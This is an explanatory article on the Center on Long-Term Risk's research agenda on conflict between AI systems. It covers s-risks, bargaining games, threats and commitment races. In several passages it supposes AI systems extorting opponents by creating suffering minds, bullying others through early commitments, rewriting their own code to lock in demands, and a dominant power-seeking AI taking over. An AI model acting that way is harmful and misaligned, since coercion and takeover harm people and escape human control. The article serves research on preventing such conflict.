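# The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda on cooperation and conflict

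## What is the Center on Long-Term Risk, and what is its agenda on conflict?

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is a research charity in London that works on the worst outcomes advanced artificial intelligence might cause, especially those involving enormous suffering. According to its *About us* page, its current concerns are harmful propensities in AI systems and failures of cooperation between them. CLR began in 2013, operated for years inside the Swiss charity Effective Altruism Foundation, and became independent at the end of 2021. CLR's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) lists two streams of research. The empirical stream studies "personas", bundles of correlated traits that a language model shows across many situations, with a growing focus on malevolent personas. The conceptual stream studies safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better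 off whatever their original strategies were.

The conceptual stream goes back to *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda that CLR researcher Jesse Clifton published in January 2020. Clifton (2020) asked how people could keep powerful AI systems out of destructive conflict with one another. The main claim is that AI systems could fight, or carry out threats, even though all of them would have preferred some available settlement, and that the losses could grow with their power. Clifton drew on international relations, game theory, behavioural economics, machine learning, decision theory (the study of rational choice) and formal epistemology (the mathematical study of rational belief). The agenda consists of a long list of open questions and a handful of worked examples.

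### The main terms

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is mainly concerned with s-risks, or suffering risks, which are risks of events that bring about suffering on an astronomical scale. In December 2019, CLR posted a preface to its agenda on the web forum LessWrong that defined this scale as far more suffering than has occurred on Earth so far. One reader replied that a fairly ordinary science-fiction future might meet this definition if people settled a great many planets where life was about as good and as bad as it is on Earth now. CLR soon adopted a relative standard, under which the suffering must be significant compared with the amount one should expect the future to contain anyway.

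DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* divides s-risks by cause. They are incidental when suffering is a by-product of some large project, such as running detailed simulations of evolution. They are natural when no agent contributes to the suffering, as with wild animals, and agential when somebody causes harm on purpose. Clifton's agenda is about agential s-risks, mostly the harm that one party inflicts or threatens to inflict during a conflict.

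The moral outlook behind this work is suffering-focused ethics. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) uses the term for moral views that give primary or particular importance to preventing suffering. Some negative utilitarians hold that no amount of happiness can make up for an increase in intense suffering. Other people also value happiness, freedom and much else, but think that extreme suffering should weigh very heavily. Most suffering-focused views are pluralistic in this way, and CLR describes its own position as a commonsensical pluralism. Readers of the agenda don't need to share that position. Clifton wrote it mainly for people in AI safety and strategy, and expected its questions to matter on a wide range of moral views.

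Transformative AI is AI that brings a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky (2016) introduced this definition in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The definition depends only on an AI's effect on the world, so a system that could do little except speed up scientific discovery might qualify, even if it were nothing like a human mind. This breadth suits Clifton's purpose, because governments or companies that rely on narrow but powerful AI tools could get into a catastrophic standoff even if those tools had no sweeping goals of their own.

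A cooperation failure is an outcome of interaction, such as conflict or coercion, that leaves every party worse off than an available alternative. For example, two countries might fight a war, with deaths on both sides, that ends with the same border a treaty could have set.

### Two games

Game theory makes this idea precise. A game consists of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff for each player under every combination of choices. A payoff is a number for how good that player considers an outcome, so it can reflect concern for other people as well as a desire for money. Clifton gives the Prisoner's Dilemma the following payoffs, with the row player's number first.

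| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

In the usual story, the police question two suspects in separate rooms, and the numbers are years in prison. If both stay silent (cooperate), each serves one year. If both inform (defect), each serves two. If only one informs, that one goes free and the other serves three. If the column player stays silent, the row player gets 0 by informing and −1 by staying silent. If the column player informs, the row player gets −2 by informing and −3 by staying silent. Informing is better either way, and the column player can reason the same way, so both inform.

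Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game, meaning the only set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Yet both suspects would prefer the top left cell. Moving there would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It would raise both payoffs from −2 to −1. Political scientists have long modelled arms races this way. Two states would both be better off if both disarmed, but neither wants to be the only one without weapons, so both arm.

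In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and a driver who swerves alone loses face. Swerving counts as cooperation and driving on as defection.

| Chicken | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Defect** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

The best choice now depends on the other driver. If the other driver will swerve, driving on gives 1 and swerving gives 0. If the other will drive on, swerving gives −1 and driving on gives −10. So there are two Nash equilibria in which one player drives on and the other swerves, and each player prefers the one in which the other swerves. In another equilibrium, both choose at random. With these payoffs, each drives on one time in ten, which makes swerving and driving on equally good for the other player (both average −0.1), and they crash once in a hundred games on average. They can also crash without randomising,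 if each holds out for the equilibrium they prefer.

To compare the games, Clifton borrows a distinction from the social scientists Macy and Flache. "Greed" is how much a player gains by defecting rather than cooperating when the other player cooperates, and "fear" is how much they gain by doing so when the other defects. In the Prisoner's Dilemma both are 1. In Chicken greed is still 1, but fear is −9, so a player who expects the other to defect does better by cooperating.

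This difference affects what would help. The two suspects need a reliable way to promise "I will stay silent if you do", because both prefer mutual silence to the outcome they get. The two drivers both prefer any other outcome to a crash, but they disagree over who should give way. One driver can use a reliable promise not to swerve to pressure the other into swerving. For example, a driver who conspicuously throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other must swerve to avoid a crash. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

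### How AI systems could end up in the bad outcome

Two AI systems could face the same problem as the drivers. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni imagines that each can lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a contested resource, and that each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before either sees the other's. The demands then add up to 120 per cent, and neither successor can back down, although many splits would have been better for both than a ruinous fight.

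Threats can go wrong in a similar way. In one of Clifton's examples, a threatener demands resources from a target. If the target gives in, the target loses 5 and the threatener gains 5, which is coercion but wastes nothing. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. Without the threat, both would have stood at 0. CLR worries most about threats of this kind. If the target cares about the welfare of others, the obvious thing to threaten is their suffering. CLR writes in the preface that threats against altruistic values may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. It cites the Cold War as a precedent for the danger of threats in general but gives no numerical estimate.

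Clifton also expects that losses from failed bargaining may rise massively with the parties' capabilities. In the Chicken game, whether average losses rise depends on which payoffs change. Multiplying every number in the table by a thousand leaves the equilibria unchanged, with still one crash in a hundred games under random play, but makes each crash a thousand times worse. If only the crash gets worse, from −10 to −1,000, as it might with deadlier weapons, players in the random equilibrium become more careful. They drive on once in a thousand games and crash once in a million, so the average loss from crashes falls from 0.1 to 0.001.

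So greater destructive power does not by itself imply greater expected losses. The concern also depends on stakes rising across the board, or on players knowing too little about each other, committing too early or reasoning badly. Clifton takes all of these possibilities seriously, and doubts that AI systems or the people operating them will always behave like the rational players in textbooks.

Machines may also change the games themselves. Clifton singles out their ability to make credible commitments (promises or threats that others have good reason to believe), to modify themselves or build successors, and to model other agents. Any of these abilities might make peace easier to reach or conflict more likely, and a large share of the agenda's questions are about which effect they will have.

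### The six parts of the agenda

The agenda has an introduction followed by six parts, each with a note on the fields it belongs to, because Clifton expected different parts to attract different readers.

| Part | Main questions | Fields |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy and governance | Will one actor dominate when transformative AI arrives, or will many share power? Which policies would make conflict less likely? | Public policy, international relations, game theory, AI |
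| Credibility | When can AI systems rely on one another's promises and threats, especially if they can read each other's code? | Game theory, behavioural economics, AI |
| Peaceful bargaining | Which strategies avoid destructive conflict and still appeal to rational agents? | Game theory, international relations, AI |
| Contemporary AI architectures | What can researchers learn about cooperation from the learning systems they already have? | Machine learning, game theory |
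| Humans in the loop | How will people behave when they oversee AI systems or bargain with them? | Machine learning, behavioural economics |
| Foundations of rational agency | How should an agent with limited computing power decide? Should it treat its own choice as evidence of what similar agents will do? | Formal epistemology, decision theory, AI |

Much of the agenda is about why conflict happens. Clifton's most direct proposals for avoiding it are in the part on peaceful bargaining. One is the surrogate goal, which an agent adopts so that others will threaten that goal instead of what the agent really values. On its *Research* page, the Center on Long-Term Risk still describes the agenda as an influence on its priorities, especially its work on safe Pareto improvements.

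The section on strategy starts with the idea that a single dominant actor would have nobody left to fight. Clifton doesn't treat this as settled, because scholars of international relations have found it hard to say which distributions of power are safest. He also proposes case studies of nuclear deterrence, ransomware, hostage-taking and extortion rackets, which might show what threateners gain, what their targets lose, and what makes some targets more vulnerable.

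The same part lists the ways the research could backfire as a subject for study. A better understanding of credible commitment might make threats more effective and more common. Some critics hold that Cold War strategists did harm by naively applying idealised models of rationality, and Clifton accepts that work on AI conflict could repeat the mistake.

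## How did a group focused on suffering come to work on AI conflict?

CLR's work on AI conflict goes back to December 2011, when Brian Tomasik, an essayist who writes about reducing suffering, asked whether people with that aim should want humanity to settle other planets. He thought settlement would probably increase suffering, but that people who feared this should make a deal with the would-be settlers instead of fighting them. The group that is now CLR developed a lasting interest in how parties with different values reach such deals and what happens when they fail to.

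### Tomasik's early essays

Tomasik's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011, revised until 2019) puts the chance that space colonisation would cause more suffering than it prevented at about 70 per cent. This estimate counts only suffering, and Tomasik accepted that colonisation would plausibly increase happiness too. Settlers might take wild animals to new planets, or run simulations of nature in which most animals die painfully soon after birth. They might rely on "suffering subroutines", software similar enough to a brain's pain systems that it really suffers. AI systems in a conflict might simulate huge numbers of battles to plan their next move, in enough detail for the simulated fighters to matter morally.

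One reason for doubt was that human settlers might keep out aliens who would do worse. To see how much this mattered, Tomasik gave colonisation by aliens a value of −1 and colonisation by compassionate humans a value of −0.5. He assumed an even chance that compassionate humans would lose control, for example to a rogue AI, with results as bad as alien colonisation. Colonisation from Earth would then be worth −0.75 on average, so it would be better than staying at home only if the chance of aliens coming instead was above 75 per cent, a figure he found hard to defend. The inputs are guesses, and he remained unsure whether colonisation would be good or bad on balance.

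Even so, Tomasik advised against trying to stop it. He thought its supporters would probably prevail, because the people who developed the technology would end up with most of the world's power. Opponents had a tiny chance of stopping it entirely, but a much better chance of winning some safeguards, such as limits on simulations that contain suffering. Tomasik credits the researcher Carl Shulman with this view and writes that he resisted it at first. He also worried that a confrontational movement would give concern about suffering a bad name.

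Tomasik (2013) illustrated the idea with a numerical example in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*. In it, deep ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists want to end suffering in the wild even if most habitats disappear. Both are racing to control the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the broad abilities of a human mind, and the winner will decide the future. Total victory is worth 100 to either side and defeat is worth 0. If the two sides are evenly matched, a fight is worth 50 to each on average.

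Suppose the welfarists offer to remove only 60 per cent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals can do without, and to keep some of every species. The ecologists might find this about 60 per cent as good as victory, in which case each side gets 60 for certain. The philosopher Toby Ord describes a smaller bargain of this kind in *Moral Trade*. Paul, who doesn't think animals matter morally, gives up meat, and in return Victoria, who cares a great deal about animals, gives one per cent of her income to fighting poverty. Both think the trade makes the world better.

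These gains depend on what the parties want. Tomasik imagined an agent for whom the value of matter rises with the square of the amount it controls. For this agent, an even chance of getting all the matter, M, is worth M²/2 on average and a guaranteed half is worth only M²/4, so it prefers to fight. He thought such agents were rare. He also noted that people can become less willing to compromise when offered money to give up a sacred value, although they may trade it for another sacred value. He accepted that the terms of a bargain would reflect power, since neither side would take much less than it expected to win by fighting. He cited the political scientist James Fearon, who had made the same point about states on the brink of war.

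In December 2013, Tomasik turned to competition between states in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*. He expected governments to take over the development of advanced AI eventually, and feared that a race between them would encourage them to skimp on safety and use AI as a weapon. The remedies he listed included better ways to verify treaties and more work in game theory and international relations on how arms races start and stop. He also quoted a discouraging 1986 study by Ted Greenwood, which found that no arms control agreement had ever stopped the United States from pursuing a technology it wanted and could develop. Tomasik suspected that donors would do more good by funding direct technical work like that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that studied the mathematics of safe AI.

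By 2013, these essays already covered much of what Clifton later drew on, including bargaining theory, arms races and the literature on war. But they were mostly about human factions and governments fighting over AI, while Clifton's agenda is largely about conflicts in which AI systems are themselves parties.

### From a volunteer institute to a research agenda

Volunteers founded CLR in July 2013, the month in which Tomasik wrote his essay on compromise. They called it the Foundational Research Institute (FRI). The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page records no expenses for that year and $28,422 for 2014. In 2015 two Swiss groups, GBS Switzerland and Effective Altruism Switzerland, ran its activities. They were the predecessors of the Effective Altruism Foundation, which closed in 2025. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out, with evidence and argument, how to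 do the most good.)

In its first years the institute spent a lot of time on whether AI safety work as a whole would increase or reduce suffering. The question was natural if Tomasik's 70 per cent figure was right, because safe AI might allow humanity to survive and colonise space. In *Suffering-focused AI safety*, Gloor (2016) thought the institute had given the question too much attention. Gloor argued that AI safety was a broad category and that it made more sense to look for the parts of it that would prevent the worst outcomes.

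Gloor sorted bad outcomes from superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human) into three types. In the first, the builders get exactly what they intended, but their aims are cruel or disregard minds unlike their own. In the second, the near miss, well-meaning builders make a mistake. An AI meant to fill the universe with happy beings might fill it with miserable ones because of an error in how its goal describes happiness. In the third, nobody controls the AI, and it causes suffering as a by-product of pursuing an unrelated goal. Gloor proposed "fail-safe" measures to limit the suffering if control failed. For example, designers could give an AI a modest backup goal that takes over when its main goal fails certain safety checks.

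Conflict was only a small part of this scheme. Gloor mentioned warfare as one of several ways an uncontrolled AI might cause suffering, and had in mind wars between AIs from different civilisations that met while colonising space.

Three months later David Althaus and Lukas Gloor set out the general case in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). They objected to the common view that human extinction is the worst possible outcome. To separate s-risks from existential risks, which threaten to destroy humanity or its potential, they imagined an event that adds 10²⁵ unhappy beings to a future with 10³⁵ happy ones. Only one being in ten billion is unhappy, so humanity has hardly lost its potential, but the suffering is still astronomical. They compared efforts to prevent extinction to buying lottery tickets over all possible futures, some wonderful and some terrible, and argued that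 people who care most about suffering should try to improve the tickets. They also mentioned, in a single sentence, that one side in a conflict might use suffering to extort concessions from a more compassionate side.

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, brought these ideas to an academic journal, *Informatica*, and gave more attention to extortion. A superintelligent AI in conflict with an opponent that cares about suffering might create large numbers of suffering minds to pressure that opponent. They recommended research on this danger in economics, game theory and decision theory, which are among the main fields of Clifton's agenda.

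They also found a problem with Gloor's backup goals. A backup goal of reducing suffering would protect against some s-risks but could lead to others, because other AIs could coerce an AI with that goal by creating suffering. One response, which they took from MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, was to avoid giving an AI a complete description of human values, which an accident or an extortionist could invert. Surrogate goals, which divert threats towards something harmless, address the same problem.

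By 2018 people around the institute were calling moral views "downside-focused" if, in practice, they mainly recommend making bad things less likely. On such views, progress in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) helps because an AI that cares about suffering would avoid a great deal of it. But partial success could produce an AI whose goals are almost right but still harmful, or one that others can threaten. Work on bargaining looked like a way to get the benefits with less of the danger.

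In *A typology of s-risks* (December 2018), Baumann divided s-risks into incidental, agential and natural kinds. He also distinguished risks that people cause by acting from those they fail to prevent, and known risks from those nobody has thought of yet. His agential category includes harm from sadism, hatred and the wish to punish, as well as threats during an escalating war. In *Risk factors for s-risks* (2019), Baumann examined conditions that could make many s-risks more likely, such as polarisation, diverging values, and weak security and law enforcement. People can work on these conditions without predicting which s-risk will occur.

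Clifton's agenda followed in January 2020. The version on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for the movement, introduces it as the Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda. The institute took the name Center on Long-Term Risk later that year.

### The argument for working on conflict

None of these texts contains the whole case for making AI conflict a priority. Put together, it goes roughly like this:

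1. Preventing suffering, especially extreme suffering, matters most.
2. Most of the suffering that people can still prevent may lie in the far future.
3. AI will shape that future.
4. The worst outcomes involve agents who cause harm on purpose.
5. Threats and conflict give agents a reason to cause such harm.
6. Few other people work on this.

So people who want to prevent suffering should try to keep AI systems out of destructive conflict. Many people, including some who share CLR's ethics, reject at least one of these premises.

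Sotala and Gloor collect several ideas that suggest suffering matters most. One is that a benefit counts for more the worse off the recipient is. Another is that making existing people happy matters more than creating new happy people. Some Buddhists and Epicureans think of happiness as simply the absence of suffering. Classical utilitarians disagree with all of this. For them, 10²⁰ happy lives are as good as 10²⁰ miserable lives are bad, and astronomical suffering may be acceptable if it brings an even larger amount of happiness.

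A classical utilitarian can agree that s-risks are terrible and still spend every pound on preventing extinction. The Center on Long-Term Risk's own pluralist position is milder than the premise, since it holds only that large amounts of happiness cannot easily outweigh extreme suffering. Someone who gives suffering only moderate extra weight needs the other premises to be stronger.

**Most suffering may lie in the far future.** The argument for this rests mainly on how many minds could exist. Sotala and Gloor cite estimates that the energy of a single star could support 10²⁵ minds and that humanity might reach tens of millions of galaxies. If one in a billion of the minds around a single star suffered, that would be 10¹⁶ minds, more than a million times the number of people alive now.

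It is much harder to say whether anything like this will happen. Althaus and Gloor point out that there are many routes to astronomical suffering, and that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. They are right that this chance can be larger than it seems. If ten independent routes each had a 2 per cent chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 18 per cent. But nobody knows whether the individual chances are as high as 2 per cent, or whether the routes are independent.

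Optimists have arguments too, some of which Sotala and Gloor discuss. Ben West, a writer on effective altruism, thinks that people are mostly lazy rather than evil, and will stop causing suffering when technology gives them a cheaper way to get what they want, such as meat grown from cells. Shulman has pointed out that even a slight bias towards kindness could lead future civilisations to produce far more intense pleasure than intense pain. Althaus and Gloor expect the future to contain more happiness than suffering, though they think the million-to-one ratio that some prominent effective altruists gave them is much too high. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, considers outcomes worse than extinction very unlikely, and much less likely than extinction. Such outcomes are a narrower category than s-risks, since they don't include the future with one unhappy being in ten billion.

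A more radical doubt comes from inside CLR. In *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), Kollin, Clifton (who wrote the 2020 agenda), DiGiovanni and Macé start from the difficulty of giving non-arbitrary probabilities to far-future consequences. According to CLR's summary, they develop ways of setting aside the consequences about which one has no idea what would be best, and conclude that this favours helping people in the near term. If they are right, people would have little reason to work on far-future suffering, even if most suffering lies there.

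**AI will shape that future.** *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016), an essay from the same circle, gives a reason to focus on AI. AI systems smarter than humans would plausibly be better than humans at preserving themselves and their goals, so a person who influences those goals early could affect what happens for a very long time.

In his essay on compromise, Tomasik questioned this, writing that reliable goal preservation seemed very hard to achieve in systems as complex as AGI, especially over billions of years. If goals drift, a peaceful settlement between early AI systems may not last. A weaker form of the premise can still hold, because a war could do permanent damage even if the goals of those who fought it later changed. AI may also cause a great deal of suffering long before anyone settles another galaxy.

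**The worst outcomes involve agents who cause harm on purpose.** This is perhaps the weakest step in the argument. According to DiGiovanni, the most likely foreseeable cause of s-risks is advanced technology in the hands of agents willing to cause massive suffering in pursuit of their goals, "intentionally or not". An AI that runs painful simulations for scientific purposes fits this description, although it does not aim to hurt anyone. Most of the suffering in Gloor's list for uncontrolled AI is also a by-product.

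Deliberate harm may still deserve more concern, because an agent that wants to cause suffering, or to make a threat as frightening as possible, will look for effective ways to do it. Incidental suffering may require little sacrifice to avoid. Gloor guessed that an AI devoted to creating happiness might eliminate most of the suffering it caused by giving up no more than 15 per cent of the happiness, if it was willing to cooperate with people who cared about that suffering. That would not help with an AI that had no reason to cooperate.

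People who think indifference is the bigger danger have a reason to prefer moral advocacy, or persuading more people to care about animals, digital minds and suffering in general. Gloor listed this as a way to improve outcomes in which humans stay in control of AI, and noted that the institute had already thought about it a great deal. Such advocacy does little if humans lose control, and it may matter less if people's values would converge anyway after enough reflection. In 2013, Tomasik discussed it with the AI researcher Paul Christiano in the comments on Christiano's blog post *Against moral advocacy*. Years later, a participant in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *What are your thoughts on A longtermist critique* still saw good arguments on both sides of the convergence question.

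Others agree that deliberate harm is the main worry, but would start with the people who might commit it. The Center for Reducing Suffering cites Hitler and Stalin as examples of what leaders with malevolent traits (narcissism, psychopathy and sadism) can do, and refers readers to *Reducing risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020). Keeping such people out of power would reduce the risk of cruelty for its own sake, which better bargaining might not do. The two approaches overlap, since a sadistic leader may enjoy carrying out a threat that a more ordinary leader would regret.

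Threats and conflict give agents a reason to cause suffering. An AI with no interest in suffering gains nothing by causing it unless someone else would make concessions to prevent it. Then the AI has a reason to threaten it, and perhaps to carry out the threat so that others will believe the next one. Extreme suffering could therefore come about without sadism, which is probably the main attraction of the argument.

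But a threat that works is not carried out, so it causes no suffering beyond the fear of it, and Tomasik's example of the ecologists and the welfarists illustrates that both sides usually do better by settling. An argument that threats are a serious risk therefore needs a reason why bargaining would break down, such as a commitment race. It also needs more than one powerful agent, although the second might be extraterrestrial.

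The philosopher Phil Torres expects space colonisation to lead to violent conflict. A reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, accepts that s-risks belong in any discussion of humanity's cosmic future but calls Torres's Hobbesian picture of that future largely flawed. Even people who take conflict seriously may see it as one danger among several. *The case for suffering-focused AI governance* lists conflict alongside misuse of AI, harmful institutions and the concentration of power.

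**Few other people work on s-risks.** In 2016 Althaus and Gloor wrote that their institute was the only organisation focused mainly on them. 80,000 Hours thinks that fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on reducing them. In a field this small, one more researcher may well find something important that nobody has looked at.

Conflict in general already gets plenty of attention. Thousands of scholars study war, deterrence and bargaining, and Tomasik remarked in 2013 that effective altruists are hardly the only people who want world peace. But few of them study how these things change when AI systems do the bargaining. The number of people working on s-risks may also be small because people think these risks are improbable, which is part of the reason at 80,000 Hours.

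The conclusion follows from the six premises only if research done now can make a difference. Althaus and Gloor argue that avoiding broad classes of terrible outcomes should be easier than bringing about a utopia, which requires getting nearly everything right. Their argument supports work on preventing many kinds of bad outcomes, but showing that conflict is a good place to start requires explaining why AI systems capable of finding a settlement might fail to reach one, and which of the causes people could address.

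## Why might capable AI systems end up in costly conflict?

War is puzzling if the people who start it are rational, because fighting destroys things that both sides could have shared. Suppose two countries want a territory worth 100 to each. The stronger country has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 20 by fighting. Fighting is then worth 40 on average to the stronger country (60 − 20) and 20 to the weaker one (40 − 20). Any division that gives the stronger country between 40 and 80 would leave both at least as well off as a war.

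Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that settlements like this exist under very broad conditions, and asked what could stop rational leaders from reaching one. Clifton begins from the three explanations that scholars now usually take from Fearon's article. The parties may be unable to commit credibly to a settlement, have private information they have reason to misrepresent, or be unable to divide what they are fighting over.

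### Secrets, broken promises and things nobody can divide

Private information can make it rational to risk war. Suppose country B can make country A one take-it-or-leave-it offer for the same territory, but doesn't know how strong A is. A strong A would win 60 per cent of the time, so it accepts nothing less than 40. A weak A would win 30 per cent of the time, so it accepts 10. If B offers 40, there is no war and B keeps 60. If B offers 10, it keeps 90 when A is weak, but when A is strong there is a war, from which B expects only 20. If B thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that A is weak, it expects 76 on average from the low offer, so it makes that offer. One time in five, this leads to a war that an offer of 40 would have prevented.

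If A is strong, it would like to tell B so, but it would say the same if it were weak, so B has no reason to believe it. If A could prove its strength, it would do so when strong, and B could then take silence as a sign of weakness. Clifton notes in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022) that the possibility of proof is sometimes enough for all private information to be revealed. It isn't enough when the proof would expose a vulnerability, for example if A had to show B the plans of a secret weapon.

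A result by the political scientists Fey and Ramsay, which Clifton discusses in the agenda, gives another reason for concern. When both sides have secrets about their military strength and either can walk away from a deal, a peaceful settlement exists only if war would do enough damage. The settlement has to be acceptable to each side even if that side is as strong as it might be. If the disputed territory is worth 100, each side might be strong enough to expect to win it 80 per cent of the time, and war would do 20 in damage to each, then each must receive at least 60. Together they need 120, which is more than the territory is worth. If war would do 30 in damage to each, each needs only 50 and they can settle.

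Commitment problems can cause war even when neither side has secrets. Suppose the weaker country in the first example is growing so fast that the stronger one's chance of winning will drop from 60 to 30 per cent next year. War would then be worth only 10 to the stronger country, so its rival could push its share down to about 10, whereas fighting now is worth 40. Both countries would prefer a permanent 60–40 division to a war now, but nothing would stop the rival from reopening the deal once it had grown. AI systems that improve quickly could give their competitors the same reason to attack early.

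The third explanation is weaker, because two countries that can't divide a holy site can still draw lots for it. In an example that Clifton takes from the political scientist Robert Powell, the countries consult a war simulator they both trust and give the whole territory to the winner of one simulated war. With the numbers above, the draw is worth 60 and 40 on average, compared with 40 and 20 from a real war. But the countries must still agree on the 60 per cent, which is hard if each has secrets about its own strength. The loser of the draw also gets nothing, when it could still expect 40 or 20 from fighting.

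Drawing lots for an indivisible stake works only if both sides can commit to accepting the result, so Powell (2006) treats indivisible stakes as a commitment problem. Fearon had also thought that essentially only two mechanisms, commitment problems and private information, could explain war between rational states. Clifton therefore concentrates on these two.

These explanations show when war is possible, but not how likely it is. In *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), Erik Gartzke argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compared explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin came up heads. If he is right about states, even with centuries of wars to study, we shouldn't expect the theory to give a probability of war between AI systems.

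### Threats that cost something to carry out

The commitment problem also applies to threats. In Clifton's threat game, the target loses 5 by giving in. If the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. Suppose the threatener chooses last, after the target has refused, and both get 0 if the threatener drops the threat.

Game theorists solve a game like this by starting with the last move. Once the target has refused, carrying out the threat can't change that decision. It would give the threatener −2, while dropping the threat gives 0, so a rational threatener drops it. The target can work this out in advance, so it refuses to pay.

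There is also a Nash equilibrium in which the target gives in because it expects the threatener to carry out the threat, so the threat is never tested. Game theorists exclude such empty threats by using a stricter concept, subgame perfect equilibrium. It requires every player's plan to be a best response at every point in the game, including points the players never reach. In a subgame perfect equilibrium of the one-off threat game, nobody carries out a threat.

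Real threats can still be credible. A threatener who expects to face many targets can build a reputation by carrying out threats at a loss, or can commit to a threat by removing the option of backing down. The target then gives in, because losing 5 is better than losing 10.

But the target can also commit to not giving in. If the threatener knows the target has done so, it has nothing to gain from making a threat. So each side wants to commit first, and if both commit without knowing that the other has, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2.

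### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, made this the centre of a more general worry about agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences and don't care how their present situation came about. Kokotajlo calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards, because they will usually give in to credible threats themselves unless they are worried about their reputation. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely dictate what the others do.

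The game of Chicken shows how this can go wrong. The crash rate of 1 per cent in the random equilibrium assumes that each driver is right about how often the other drives on. Suppose instead that both are too optimistic, and each is 95 per cent sure that the other will swerve. Driving on then seems to be worth 0.45 on average (0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10), while swerving seems to be worth −0.05. Both throw out their steering wheels and are certain to crash. Each has reasoned correctly from their beliefs, since driving on is the better choice for anyone more than 90 per cent sure that the other will swerve.

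A driver could avoid this by waiting to see what the other does, but would then lose the chance to commit first and make the other respond. Kokotajlo stresses that committing "first" doesn't have to mean committing earlier in time. An AI that can predict another's commitment may already be in the position of a driver who sees the other throw out the steering wheel, even if the other AI hasn't acted yet. So it may want to fix its own demands before it thinks much about anyone else's.

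Commitments can lead to conflict even when they aren't greedy. In Kokotajlo's main example, two AI systems each commit to punishing bullies severely, but they define bullying slightly differently. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which is the split that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could have received.

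Suppose two AIs have ten units to share, and one can use all ten while the other has no use for more than five. The Nash solution gives five to each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each two-thirds of the most it could use, which is about 6.7 units for the first AI and 3.3 for the second. If each AI insists on the rule that favours it, their demands total about 11.7 units, and years later they are in an all-out war over which rule is fair.

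Kokotajlo argues that AI systems smart enough to be dangerous might foresee this and still commit too early, because the advantage of committing early pushes them to decide before they have thought things through. Kokotajlo adds that even if people rarely get into ruinous fights over threats, the same may not hold for AI systems, since people find it hard to bind themselves for life and an AI might only need to change its code. Some AI systems might also be harder to retaliate against than people are, or care less about their reputation because they don't expect to meet many other powerful agents.

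These are reasons to take the problem seriously, but they don't show that commitment races will happen. Kokotajlo described the essay's claims as strong but weakly held, and was not certain that the problem was big. But a note added in September 2020 calls the problem one of the most important things to think about.

### What AI changes

The three machine abilities that Clifton singles out (commitment, self-modification and modelling other agents) bear on these problems in different ways.

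A better ability to make commitments would solve the problem of the growing rival, since the rival could bind itself to keep the 60–40 division. In human societies, enforceable contracts have made a great deal of trade possible. But the law generally won't let a blackmailer commit to a threat by arranging to go to prison if he doesn't carry it out. AI systems might be able to make commitments of that kind as easily as honest ones.

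An AI that can rewrite itself or build a successor could commit the new version to a treaty or to an unreasonable demand. AIs that can model others could settle disagreements about who would win a war, and they might even read each other's code before they act. This transparency may prevent some dangerous commitments, as when a country that watches its rival closely discovers a doomsday device before it is finished. But transparency can also make threats more effective. In a game of chicken, a driver has more reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver is sure to see it. Clifton leaves open when transparency makes commitment races safer and when it makes them worse.

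A person's anger is hard to fake and can make a threat or a refusal believable. AI systems have no such signals by default, so at first they could be worse than people at convincing one another.

The number of powerful actors also affects the risk of conflict. A unipolar world, with one dominant actor, might be safer than a multipolar one, but the transition could be dangerous because rivals would have a reason to strike before one actor became dominant. Clifton asks whether AI capabilities will jump suddenly, which might favour a single winner, and whether governments could steer towards a safer distribution of power without starting an arms race. He also asks whether new technology will favour attackers or defenders.

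*The polarity problem*, a draft paper about power-seeking AI systems that can improve themselves, suggests that multipolar worlds tend to be safer than unipolar ones. This doesn't have to contradict Clifton. A single dominant AI would also have nobody to restrain it if it had bad goals. People most worried about AI systems fighting each other and people most worried about one taking over could reasonably prefer different worlds.

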